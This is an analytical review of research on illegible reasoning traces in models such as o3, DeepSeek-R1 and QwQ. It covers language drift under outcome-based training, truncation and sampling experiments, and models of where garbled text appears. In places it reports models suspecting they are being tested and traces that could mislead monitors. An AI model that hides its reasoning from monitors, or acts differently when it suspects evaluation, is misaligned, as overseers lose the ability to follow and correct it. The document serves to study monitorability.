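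Part of this change could come from a change of topic. The share of the model's responses in alignment tests that voiced a suspicion of being tested also rose, from 2% to 20.6%. If graders come up more often, any word that can refer to a grader will do so more often. The same analysis shows this rise for "reward", which needs no new meaning to refer to a grading system. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, because English has plainer words for a grader. A fairer test would collect every mention of a grader at each checkpoint and count how many use a plain word. Longer traces don't explain the change, at least in the log scenario, because reasoning about oversight increased there while the traces stayed about the same length.

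The name "Redwood" shows how such a shift can mislead a reader. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, and METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised a test but attributed it to Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this is always a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five main scenarios, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

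Schoen also compared these checkpoints with the released o3 and found that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before safety training. Schoen attributes the worst passages in the final model to that training, which included supervised training on the traces themselves, and was surprised by the result. The comparison covers every change between the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of any one method. OpenAI has released only a few full traces from the earlier stage. They contain little of the repetition but are still odd. In one, a sentence begins "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test".

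### Is drift what happens by default?

Schoen argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning shifts the meanings of words unless a developer prevents it. This claim is more modest than some critics suggest, since Schoen doesn't say that models invent a new language or that illegible traces are unavoidable, and expects that developers could limit the problem with little effort. Schoen compares the traces to hurried personal notes, which make sense to their author but would baffle anyone else.

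Two cases outside OpenAI support this view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had hard-to-read traces after training that ignored how they were written. The second case is *CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's CodeGen team on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned programming, mathematics and software engineering partly through reinforcement learning. In a passage Schoen quotes, the team says gibberish usually lowers rewards and so declines early in training, but can increase later if some responses containing it succeed and training reinforces them, especially in long software tasks. We would expect this effect when a reward depends only on the result, and no outside provider was involved. nostalgebraist accepts the CWM case as some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish.

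nostalgebraist and 1a3orn regard o3 as an outlier. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If illegible traces were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other company to have produced them simply by using a basic recipe and not caring about readability. R1-Zero came close to that recipe, and nostalgebraist remembers its traces as much more readable than o3's. nostalgebraist's own view is that the cause is unknown, and that readability may depend on details such as the style in which a model already reasons when reinforcement learning begins.

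Schoen's best answer is that a model's readable traces are evidence against default drift only if its developer put no training pressure on them, and outsiders seldom know this. DeepSeek trained R1 to be more readable. Anthropic, whose Claude models write some of the plainest traces, applied reinforcement learning directly to the traces of earlier models. It later stopped, but it still trained newer models on examples from the older ones, and it accidentally exposed the traces of several recent models to its grading system in some training episodes. Claude's traces therefore aren't evidence of what happens without such pressure.

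nostalgebraist replies that this makes the theory hard to test. An illegible model counts in its favour, while a readable one must have had some countermeasure. R1 has served in both roles: first as an illegible model, on the strength of Jose's results, and then as a readable one whose developer had intervened. Nor can anyone assume that training on traces makes them clearer, since by Schoen's own account it made o3's worse. Schoen makes a similar complaint about the other side, that blaming each illegible model on its own training mistake explains every case afterwards and predicts none.

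1a3orn adds that the OpenAI models may amount to a single case. If OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series partly on o3's traces, which is a guess, the later models could have inherited "illusions" and "overshadow" from o3. Finding the same odd words in three models would then be weaker evidence than if each model had developed odd language independently.

Word use changed during o3's capability training, and Meta's team saw gibberish increase in an unrelated model, but this evidence is too narrow to support either side's general picture. How often this happens when nobody intervenes is still unknown, because no developer has published a large model's traces throughout a training run known to have put no pressure on the traces. nostalgebraist has made a testable prediction that Claude will never become as illegible as o3.

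### What three theorems say about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the question through mathematics and small experiments. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, which in their analysis means a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as its expected KL divergence from human language:

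$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $z$ is a trace and $y$ is an answer. $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs treat it as fixed.

Drift in this sense differs from illegibility. It is high when a model fails to write what people might write, and it is less sensitive to what the model writes instead. A model that writes exactly as people do half the time and pure gibberish the rest has a drift of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If 99.9% of its output is gibberish, its drift is about 6.9. A model that gave the same clear, correct solution every time would have infinite drift, because it would never write the other solutions people might write.

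Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that outcome-based training puts no upper limit on drift. They treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they imagine a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. They then mix it into the starting model in ever larger proportions. The expected reward rises at each step, while the drift grows without limit.

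This proves that the reward permits such a sequence, but not that training would follow it. In practice, training adjusts a model in small steps using the model's own responses, which rarely contain text to which the model assigns very low probability. Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy, which the proof leaves out. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training allows drift without necessarily causing it, and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

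According to the second theorem, supervised training can move a model only a finite distance from human language, provided the model keeps getting better at imitating a fixed set of examples. This is because the examples are themselves a fixed distance from human language. The limit depends on the examples and the starting model, and it can be large. If the examples contain odd language, the model can learn it. The theorem is therefore compatible with Schoen's account of o3, in which supervised safety training made the traces worse.

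The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward. The best possible model would put all its probability on the most likely correct answer, which requires infinite drift. Moving the highest-scoring model allowed by the cap slightly towards that ideal raises its expected reward, so the improved model must exceed the cap. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must give up some performance to keep traces readable.

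But changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. Suppose that 60% of people get a question right, whatever working they write down. A model writes exactly the same range of traces as they do but answers correctly with probability $r$. Its drift is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{r} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{1-r}$$

This comes to 0.31 at 90% accuracy, 1.18 at 99% and 2.09 at 99.9%. It approaches infinity as the accuracy nears 100%, although every trace is still as readable as a person's. The example also shows that a cap may lower accuracy very little, since a limit of 1.18 still allows 99%. The theorem shows only that there is some loss, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how large it is.

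They anticipate the point about answers, arguing that if a model writes a mistaken trace and then gives the right answer, the trace no longer means what it appears to mean. That is a fair description of such a case, and the trace would mislead a monitor. But a model can also become more accurate by more often writing the clear, correct solutions that only some people find. This also moves it away from the human average, without making its reasoning harder to read.

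### Training small models two ways

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each model, they did five runs of outcome-based reinforcement learning and five of supervised training on written solutions, for 30 runs in all.

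To estimate legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models read the part before each cut and guessed the answer the trace was leading to, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The last column below summarises the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training over all ten points. A negative value means the readers followed the traces from reinforcement learning less well.

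| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The first column counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer was right, because the untrained models often answered a question and then went on to invent new ones. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave nearly the same differences, so the supervised models' higher scores don't explain the result for Llama and Gemma.

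The contrast between new and familiar tasks depends heavily on Qwen, the only model for which the task was familiar. Qwen also differs from the others in size and original training data. Training one model on both an easy and a hard set of problems would be a better test.

There is also no measurement of the models' legibility before training. Supervised training taught them to imitate neat human solutions, which may have made their traces clearer, so reinforcement learning could look worse in the comparison without having made traces less readable. Supervised training may also explain why Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs followed each other's traces less well than models from separate supervised runs did. The supervised models all imitated the same solutions, so they would naturally follow each other's traces easily. Sullivan and Koller instead infer that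 each reinforcement learning run drifts in its own direction.

The printed examples are readable. One problem asks for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning calls $100 the cost of the dog, then subtracts the discount and correctly gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another trace it writes "2 - 25 = 23" for 25 minus 2. These are careless uses of ordinary language, and Sullivan and Koller say that the drift in their models doesn't make the traces as illegible as those of some frontier models.

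They cite Jose's 2025 paper as evidence of that illegibility and suggest it arose during outcome-based training on new tasks. They don't mention the April 2026 re-run, about six months before their own paper, in which R1's garbled text disappeared with a different provider. The theorems and experiments don't depend on Jose's data, but the R1 traces are no longer a good example of what the theory should explain.

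### Drift over training and change within a trace

None of this work measures how legibility changes within a trace. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked word use during training and found that later checkpoints used "watchers" more, but their results don't show whether the word was more common late in each trace.

The ten cuts in Sullivan and Koller's experiment look more promising, but each reader saw everything up to the cut, so its guess reflects how much of the solution had appeared by then. Early on, readers could hardly ever guess the answer from either kind of trace, so the difference between the two had to be small. That difference could grow towards the end even if the text was equally hard to follow throughout. The responses were also at most 256 tokens long, while reasoning models write thousands of tokens on GPQA.

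1a3orn measured how style changed over the course of traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote while solving puzzles about the order of events. Later in a trace, the model used fewer forms of "to be" and left out more of the spaces after punctuation. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write hasty notes. An attempt to save tokens could also explain the change, since DeepSeek had penalised this model for long traces, but the shorthand often saved none. "Dog" takes one token and the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two, and a 92-token passage of shorthand would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out. The late text was clipped but still readable, and 1a3orn's counts don't include a legibility score.

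## Whether illegible passages help the model answer correctly

Suppose that a model's trace becomes illegible partway through a chemistry question, and that the model would be right 40% of the time if it answered at that point, 45% if it continued through the illegible text, and 55% if it wrote readable reasoning of the same length instead. Continuing through the illegible text would make it 5 points more accurate than stopping but 10 points less accurate than reasoning readably, so people could reasonably call the illegible passage either useful or harmful.

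Jose's worry about monitoring arises whenever continuing the illegible reasoning gives better answers than stopping, whereas nostalgebraist claimed only that R1 would have done better with readable reasoning. In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist mentions that one could get readable reasoning by sampling several times and discarding whatever the judge rates illegible, but did not try it.

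DeepSeek's training method favours illegible passages only if the responses that contain them are right more often than other responses to the same question.

### Cutting QwQ's traces where they become illegible

Jose's truncation test on QwQ cuts each trace where the text starts to become illegible, forces an answer and compares the accuracy with that of the full trace. Sullivan and Koller report that removing the illegible parts "considerably harms performance", and take this as a sign that the text is useful to the model. The size of the effect is unclear. Sullivan and Koller give no figure, and Jose wrote in a public comment, while he was still revising the paper, that he would expect performance without the odd tokens to be worse, "though not much worse".

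Cutting short almost any trace on a hard question lowers accuracy. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length and made the models answer immediately. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 31–42% with no trace and 49–73% with the full one, depending on the model. It rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. *Reasoning Theater* reports a gradual rise for R1-0528 on the same benchmark. Neither study selected traces for illegibility, so we would expect cutting a trace at 60% of its length to lower accuracy substantially even if everything after that point was readable.

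Jose's cut also removes any readable reasoning that follows the illegible passage. A model might produce 300 garbled tokens, return to readable text, check its working and only then reach a result. Removing all of this could turn a right answer into a wrong one even if the garbled tokens contributed nothing.

The obvious control is to cut readable traces for the same questions at the same positions. Suppose cutting the illegible traces lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, and the matching cuts in readable traces lower it from 62% to 46%. The 15-point loss would then be about what stopping early normally causes. If accuracy fell by only 5 points with the readable traces, the text after the cut would seem to matter more than usual in the illegible ones.

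That control still doesn't separate the effect of the illegible passage from the effect of the reasoning after it. A researcher could separate them by also cutting the same trace just after the text becomes readable again. If accuracy is 45% before the passage, 46% just after it and 60% with the full trace, the passage added about 1 point and the later reasoning added 14. Both cuts depend on locating the passage correctly, which is difficult with a judge that gives coherent Chinese low legibility scores.

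The usual way to force an answer is to insert the marker that ends the trace, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning* that the model sometimes goes on reasoning where the answer should be. After a trace was shortened, the model would then recover some of the lost reasoning, and the test would understate the effect of the cut. Ballon and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the answer letters from a single token. That works only for multiple-choice questions, and Jose had removed the answer choices in his main R1 experiment.

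Accuracy measured from a single forced token can still be misleading. For Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, accuracy fell substantially over the last tenth of the trace. Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to formatting. In 27% of its traces, the model wrote the LaTeX command for a boxed answer, which biased the next token towards "A". A researcher who compared only the full trace with the 90% version might have wrongly concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning was harmful.

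Jose also noted in the same comment that a trace with some of its usual tokens removed is slightly unlike anything the model would normally write, and that this alone could lower accuracy. Cutting readable traces at matched positions would largely control for this too, since those cuts make the text similarly unusual.

### Whether extra tokens help regardless of content

Jose suggested that meaningless tokens could still help a model by giving it more steps in which to work on the problem internally, since it does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If so, the words themselves would not be part of the reasoning, and no monitor could recover the reasoning from them.

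Ballon and colleagues tested a question close to this one by replacing each trace with other text of the same length. The table compares accuracy with the full-length replacement text to accuracy without any trace, across the five models and two benchmarks.

| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
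| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Random tokens made little difference, so the benefit did not come from length alone. Shuffled tokens kept some of the benefit, although no reader could follow them, and a shuffled chemistry trace looks rather like the garbled R1 text that still mentioned "Hydrogenate" and C5H8. But the shuffled tokens came from a complete, coherent trace, which often names its chosen answer several times, and a model could pick this up from word counts. A garbled passage that the model wrote before finding the answer would not contain this hint.

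*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar result on a cleaner problem, in which the model must combine a sequence of elements from a mathematical group, such as the 60 even permutations of five objects, and give the result. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler of the same length, the accuracy of every open model they tested fell to its baseline. The same happened with two other groups of 60 elements, for which, according to their theory, a model can succeed without its trace.

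Both experiments inserted text that the model had not generated. If training had taught a model to compute during particular odd tokens, random text or filler might not trigger the same computation. The results make it unlikely that length alone makes a passage useful, but they don't rule out a learned response to particular tokens. A more direct test would replace a model's illegible passage with one it wrote for a different question.

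### lbernick's prefill test and the effect of length

lbernick tried a different approach with QwQ, which was to put a complete trace in place and have the model write several answers from it. lbernick then compared the accuracy of these answers with QwQ's average accuracy on the same question when it wrote its own trace. The traces that GPT-4o rated more illegible led to a higher share of correct answers, but the effect disappeared once lbernick controlled for length. lbernick described this in a comment and did not write it up fully, because of doubts about whether the judge's scores measured illegibility.

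A hypothetical set of 200 traces, half short and half long, shows how length can produce such a pattern. The long traces are more often illegible and more often lead to correct answers, but among traces of the same length, legibility makes no difference to accuracy.

| | Short traces | Long traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 40 of 80 correct (50%) | 14 of 20 correct (70%) | 54% |
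| Illegible | 10 of 20 correct (50%) | 56 of 80 correct (70%) | 66% |

Illegible traces are ahead by 12 points overall, only because most of them are long. Comparing traces within each column removes the difference.

Length can explain lbernick's result in this way only if longer traces did better, which would be surprising. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at the same question and found that the shortest were up to 34.5 percentage points more likely to be correct than the longest. Ballon and colleagues also found higher accuracy with shorter traces, although they could not control for question difficulty.

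The design of the prefill test makes the result harder still to explain. If a model writes trace $z$ for question $x$, its ordinary accuracy is the average over all the traces it might write:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,p(\text{correct} \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

Long traces can score above the model's average on a question only if shorter ones score below it, since deviations from an average sum to zero.

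Unfinished responses would upset this balance. Without a prefill, QwQ may sometimes run out of tokens before it answers, which would happen most on questions that need long traces. With a complete trace prefilled, the model only has to write the answer, so long prefilled traces would seem helpful because they were already finished. lbernick doesn't say whether this happened and remains curious about the cause. Counting the unanswered questions in the runs without a prefill would be a quick way to check.

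Controlling for length could also hide a real benefit. If Jose is right that odd tokens help by giving the model more steps, the benefit comes from the longer trace, and comparing only traces of equal length would remove it along with the distortion. The experiments with random tokens and filler make such a benefit less likely, but lbernick's test alone can't rule it out.

Even without these problems, the test would provide little evidence about stopping early, because every prefill was a complete trace, and a complete trace usually contains its own conclusion. The test therefore shows whether illegible traces as a whole tend to reach the right answer, but not what the illegible parts contributed.

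### A hundred attempts at each question

Jose's repeated-sampling analysis controls better for question difficulty. Jose took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and compared answers only to the same question, so a hard question can't produce a correlation merely by causing both illegible text and errors. The analysis found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy, but mixed effects on individual questions.

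The variation between questions may be mostly chance. With 100 samples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1. Even if legibility had no effect, about 5 of the 100 questions would show a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, and about a third would show one stronger than 0.1. Jose's reply doesn't include the number of questions with large correlations. If 30 questions had correlations stronger than 0.2, rather than the 5 expected by chance, illegible text would probably be helping on some questions and hurting on others.

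The overall result is more informative because the standard error across 10,000 samples is only about 0.01, so even an average correlation of 0.03 would be detectable. On a question that the model gets right half the time, a correlation of that size would change accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of the legibility score. Any average effect is therefore probably small, although the judge's errors will have weakened the measured correlation, perhaps considerably.

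Jose takes these results to suggest that models make some use of illegible text. If an illegible passage replaced useful reasoning and contributed nothing, he could expect accuracy to fall as illegibility rose. But accuracy would also stay level if the passages were harmless interruptions, or if they tended to come after the model had settled on an answer.

Trace length could also be hiding a small benefit from illegible text. Long traces are usually less accurate, so if illegible traces are longer, they should be less accurate too. The absence of a correlation could then mean that illegible text helps slightly, offsetting the effect of length. Controlling for length would show whether it does, and the data should already exist.

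### Whether late steps matter at all

If the last part of a trace rarely affects the answer, a model could write nonsense there without making its answers much less accurate. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the length of the chain, beyond which steps have little effect or even a negative one.

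They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, on matching brackets, simple logic and grade-school arithmetic. They introduced an error into one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted all the steps after it. They then measured the model's margin $m$, the gap between its scores for the right answer and the best wrong one, and calculated how much of it the change had removed:

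$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

They place the horizon at the step where this loss is greatest, leaving out the opening step.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the later steps cannot distinguish between two explanations for a small loss at a late step. The model may make little use of that step, or the earlier steps, which remain intact, may already be enough. Changing one step and leaving the others in place would distinguish between these explanations.

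Their results also vary more than the 70–85% range suggests. Going by the reported step counts, only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall within it. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic task, the greatest loss comes at the last of the 16 steps, so no steps lie beyond the horizon. Gemma, by contrast, was right 99% of the time on that task, and errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer.

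Little of this applies to R1 or QwQ. The three models were not trained to write long traces, the chains had at most 16 short steps, and the researchers used greedy decoding. An R1 trace on a GPQA question can run to thousands of tokens and change direction many times. On those questions, the reasoning models that Ballon and colleagues tested gained most in the part of the trace that Ye and colleagues suggest pruning.

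How much the later text in a trace helps may depend on where the model first reaches an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4–3.5 points of accuracy. The first candidate came much earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. This is consistent with the late gains on GPQA Diamond, where many traces may not contain a candidate answer until well past the middle.

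R1-0528 shows the same variation. *Reasoning Theater* trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict the model's answer. Stopping each GPQA Diamond trace as soon as the probe was 80% confident saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Many traces evidently continue long after the answer is settled, even though average accuracy keeps rising to the end.

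An illegible passage could therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it comes before or after the model has settled on an answer. To test this in QwQ, a researcher could mark the first candidate answer in each trace and run the truncation test separately on passages before and after it. If accuracy fell sharply when the trace was cut before a passage that follows the candidate answer, that would be hard to explain unless the model was still using the later text.

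### Why reading a step doesn't reveal its importance

It is hard to judge from appearance whether a garbled passage helps, since appearance is a poor guide even for readable text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in mathematics traces by having the model continue 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it. The step's advantage is the change in how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry trace, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of a mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

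Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed this probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. Language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. Models trained for the task did better on traces that ended in wrong answers, but on those that ended in correct answers they achieved only 10–20% of the score possible with perfect knowledge.

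If almost all readable steps make no measurable difference, it would not be surprising for an illegible passage to make none either. But a step with no advantage can still be necessary, because advantage compares the step with what the model would otherwise have written at that point, not with writing nothing. If every continuation works out the same sum, that sum has no advantage, though the model may need it to get the answer. Du and colleagues' method therefore comes close to comparing illegible reasoning with readable reasoning, provided that most of the fresh continuations are readable. The truncation test makes the model answer straight away, so it could show a large loss for a passage that has no advantage.

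Their figures may not hold for R1 or QwQ. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the problems were all mathematical, and only the smallest model ran in reasoning mode. To save computing time, the team left out that model's traces of more than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total. If illegible text appears mostly late in long traces, the excluded traces are the most likely to contain it.

The method would work on any model that can continue from a prefill. A researcher would need to sample continuations from just before and just after an illegible passage, on a server known to work correctly. Du and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point change across one passage takes about 392 continuations from each point. Averaging over 100 passages would take far fewer continuations per passage and would show whether illegible text helps in general, which matters more here than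 whether one passage helped.

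## Why illegible text would gather late in long traces

Reasoning traces may begin in readable prose and end in garbled text because the risk of garbling grows with length, for example if the model loses track of a long context. A small, constant risk can produce the same pattern if the model seldom returns to readable prose. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing where garbled text starts and how long it lasts, and few published results record either.

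### Where the trouble starts in each case

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of legibility by position for R1, QwQ or o3. The evidence on position is much weaker than that:

| Case | Where the trouble starts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1 served by Targon | Partway through, at unknown positions | Excerpts and whole-trace scores |
| QwQ-32B | Unknown | Whole-trace scores |
| Loops in small distilled models | Partway through, often lasting to the end | Automatic detection and close study of a few traces |
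| Serving faults | At the first words with some faults, partway through with others | Bug reports |
| o3 | Soon after the beginning | One reader's impression |
| R1 with very long inputs | In the first lines of one printed trace | Anecdotes |

o3 is a weaker example of a late decline than it seems. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist writes that o3's traces become opaque "pretty soon", which puts the change nearer the beginning, so most of the middle is opaque as well as the end.

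The anecdotes about R1 come from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of how the model reasons. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues hid a made-up fact in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents and asked R1 to find it. R1 succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts, but sometimes it became "overwhelmed" and wrote incoherent text. In the trace they print, R1 breaks off after about 16 words and starts a Chinese introduction to a design pattern in the Java programming language. The passage is irrelevant but legible to a programmer who reads Chinese. It also comes near the start of the trace, though late in the context as a whole.

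In a second test, R1 had to state a historical fact, solve ten contest problems and then repeat the fact. It skipped the first step in 30% of 50 attempts. It recalled the fact in nearly 85% of the rest, leaving about five failures, some of which were memory lapses and others gibberish. This is the closest to a report of R1 breaking down late in its own reasoning, but there are only a few such traces, and a serving fault could also explain them.

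Loops are the best-documented case. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 normal samples and found that the frequency of words such as "But" and "Wait", and the model's attention to them, peaked just before the repetition began. Nobody has shown a similar pattern before garbled text.

### A constant risk can look like a late decline

A simple model shows how little it takes to make garbled text gather late. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system. Suppose that each token has a fixed chance $h$ of starting a garbled stretch, and that the stretch then lasts until the trace ends. The chance that the text at position $t$ is garbled is

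$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

Suppose every trace is 20,000 tokens long, the chance $h$ that garbling starts is 0.00002 (one in 50,000) at every token, and garbling lasts to the end of the trace once it starts. Averaged over many traces, about 9% of the first half is garbled and about 26% of the second half. The second half has more because it includes garbling that began in the first half as well as garbling that begins in the second. As $h$ gets smaller, the ratio between the two halves approaches three to one.

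The second half of the traces contains more garbled text, but the points where garbling begins are split almost evenly between the two halves. About 33% of the traces become garbled at some point, and 55% of those do so in the first half.

Under the same model, a 5,000-token trace has a 10% chance of containing garbled text, compared with 33% for a 20,000-token trace. A correlation between length and illegibility is therefore not evidence that a reasoning model writes less legibly as its trace gets longer.

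The useful measure is the hazard, the chance that garbling starts at a given position in a trace that has been clean so far. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) argues that, for long tasks in general, the share of runs without an error falls over time whether the error rate is constant or rising, so only the hazard distinguishes the two cases.

Serval tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, by having it keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to count the records so far, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but the hazard of a flagging error rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

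Even a rising hazard does not by itself show that the model got worse, because the late steps of this task were harder. A code could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only once that many steps had passed. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, which is no sign of decline. But false alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. A rising hazard in a chemistry trace could mislead in the same way if the hardest step, such as working out the orientation of each group, comes last.

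### What recovery does to the curve

Now suppose that a garbled stretch has a fixed chance $r$ of ending at each token, so that it lasts $1/r$ tokens on average. The formula becomes

$$P(t) = \frac{h}{h+r}\left(1 - e^{-(h+r)t}\right)$$

The curve climbs at first and then levels off at $h/(h+r)$, where as many stretches end as begin. With the same $h$ and trace length as before, the results are:

| Average length of a stretch | Garbled in first half | Garbled in second half | Level the curve approaches |
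|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 9% | 26% | 100% |
| 10,000 tokens | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If garbled stretches last about 1,000 tokens, the two halves of the trace are almost equally garbled. A constant risk of garbling therefore explains a late concentration only if each stretch lasts for a large part of the trace.

According to nostalgebraist, badly served copies of R1 lapse into unrelated words "intermittently", which implies that they recover. The illegibility scores for R1 traces from Targon also suggest recovery, because their spread is consistent with many lightly damaged traces and a smaller number of ruined ones. If a garbled stretch began at a random place and never ended, it would ruin about half of the trace on average, and the judge would probably give most affected traces a very high illegibility score.

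If Targon's garbled stretches were mostly short, a constant risk of starting one would have spread them almost evenly through the traces. A strong concentration near the end would then need another cause, such as a risk that rose along the trace or stretches that became harder for the model to leave. The final answers are clear, so the model must recover at some point, but it could do so all at once when the answer begins. The marker that ends the trace is a strong cue, and DeepSeek trained R1 to write readable answers after it.

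### What temperature does

Temperature can change the risk per token enormously. Suppose that at some point in a trace one token is clearly right, and that 100,000 unsuitable tokens each score 18 points lower. (These raw scores are also called logits.) The share of the probability that the unsuitable tokens hold together at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{100{,}000\,e^{-18/T}}{1 + 100{,}000\,e^{-18/T}}$$

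| Temperature | Share held by unsuitable tokens | Expected number drawn in 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 1 in 100 million | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.0017% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.15% | 30 |
| 1.2 | 3.0% | about 590 |

A stray token would turn up in about one trace in 5,000 at a temperature of 0.6, but dozens would turn up in every trace at 1.0. The 18-point gap is an assumption, and real models don't have such a uniform tail, but the calculation shows how a low temperature could reduce illegible text, as Jose found.

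With a top-p cut-off of 0.95, the sampler discards all the unsuitable tokens in this example unless they hold more than 5% of the probability, which happens above a temperature of about 1.24. At a temperature of 1, a server that ignored the cut-off would therefore produce far more unsuitable tokens than one that applied it.

A software error in the scores can have exactly the same effect as a higher temperature. If the error multiplied every score by 0.6, the gap would shrink from 18 to 10.8. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would then give the same probabilities as a model without the error at a temperature of 1, because 10.8/0.6 equals 18. A researcher couldn't tell from the text alone which of the two had happened.

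Temperature normally stays the same throughout a response, so it doesn't by itself make the end worse than the beginning. It affects how often stray tokens appear, but whether they accumulate depends on what the model does after writing one.

### How one bad token leads to others

A model may continue with normal text after a stray token, as it would after a typo. But its training data also includes corrupted files and badly scanned pages, in which one meaningless fragment tends to follow another. So the more fragments the recent text contains, the more probable another becomes.

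Suppose each stray token causes $R$ further stray tokens on average. If $R$ is below 1, a single accident produces a burst of $1/(1-R)$ stray tokens on average, counting the first. That is 2 tokens if $R$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once $R$ reaches 1, this average has no limit, and above 1 a burst may never end. A higher temperature would raise both the number of accidents and $R$, so a modest increase in temperature could turn isolated glitches into long garbled passages.

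There is good evidence that models repeat the kinds of mistake they have already made, though it concerns wrong numbers rather than garbled words. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors.

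The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length also reduced accuracy. Larger models were just as prone to repeating mistakes. Models that reasoned before each reply were not affected by earlier mistakes, which makes it less certain that the effect applies to R1 or QwQ. However, recovering from a wrong total in an earlier turn is a different task from recovering from nonsense in the middle of a trace.

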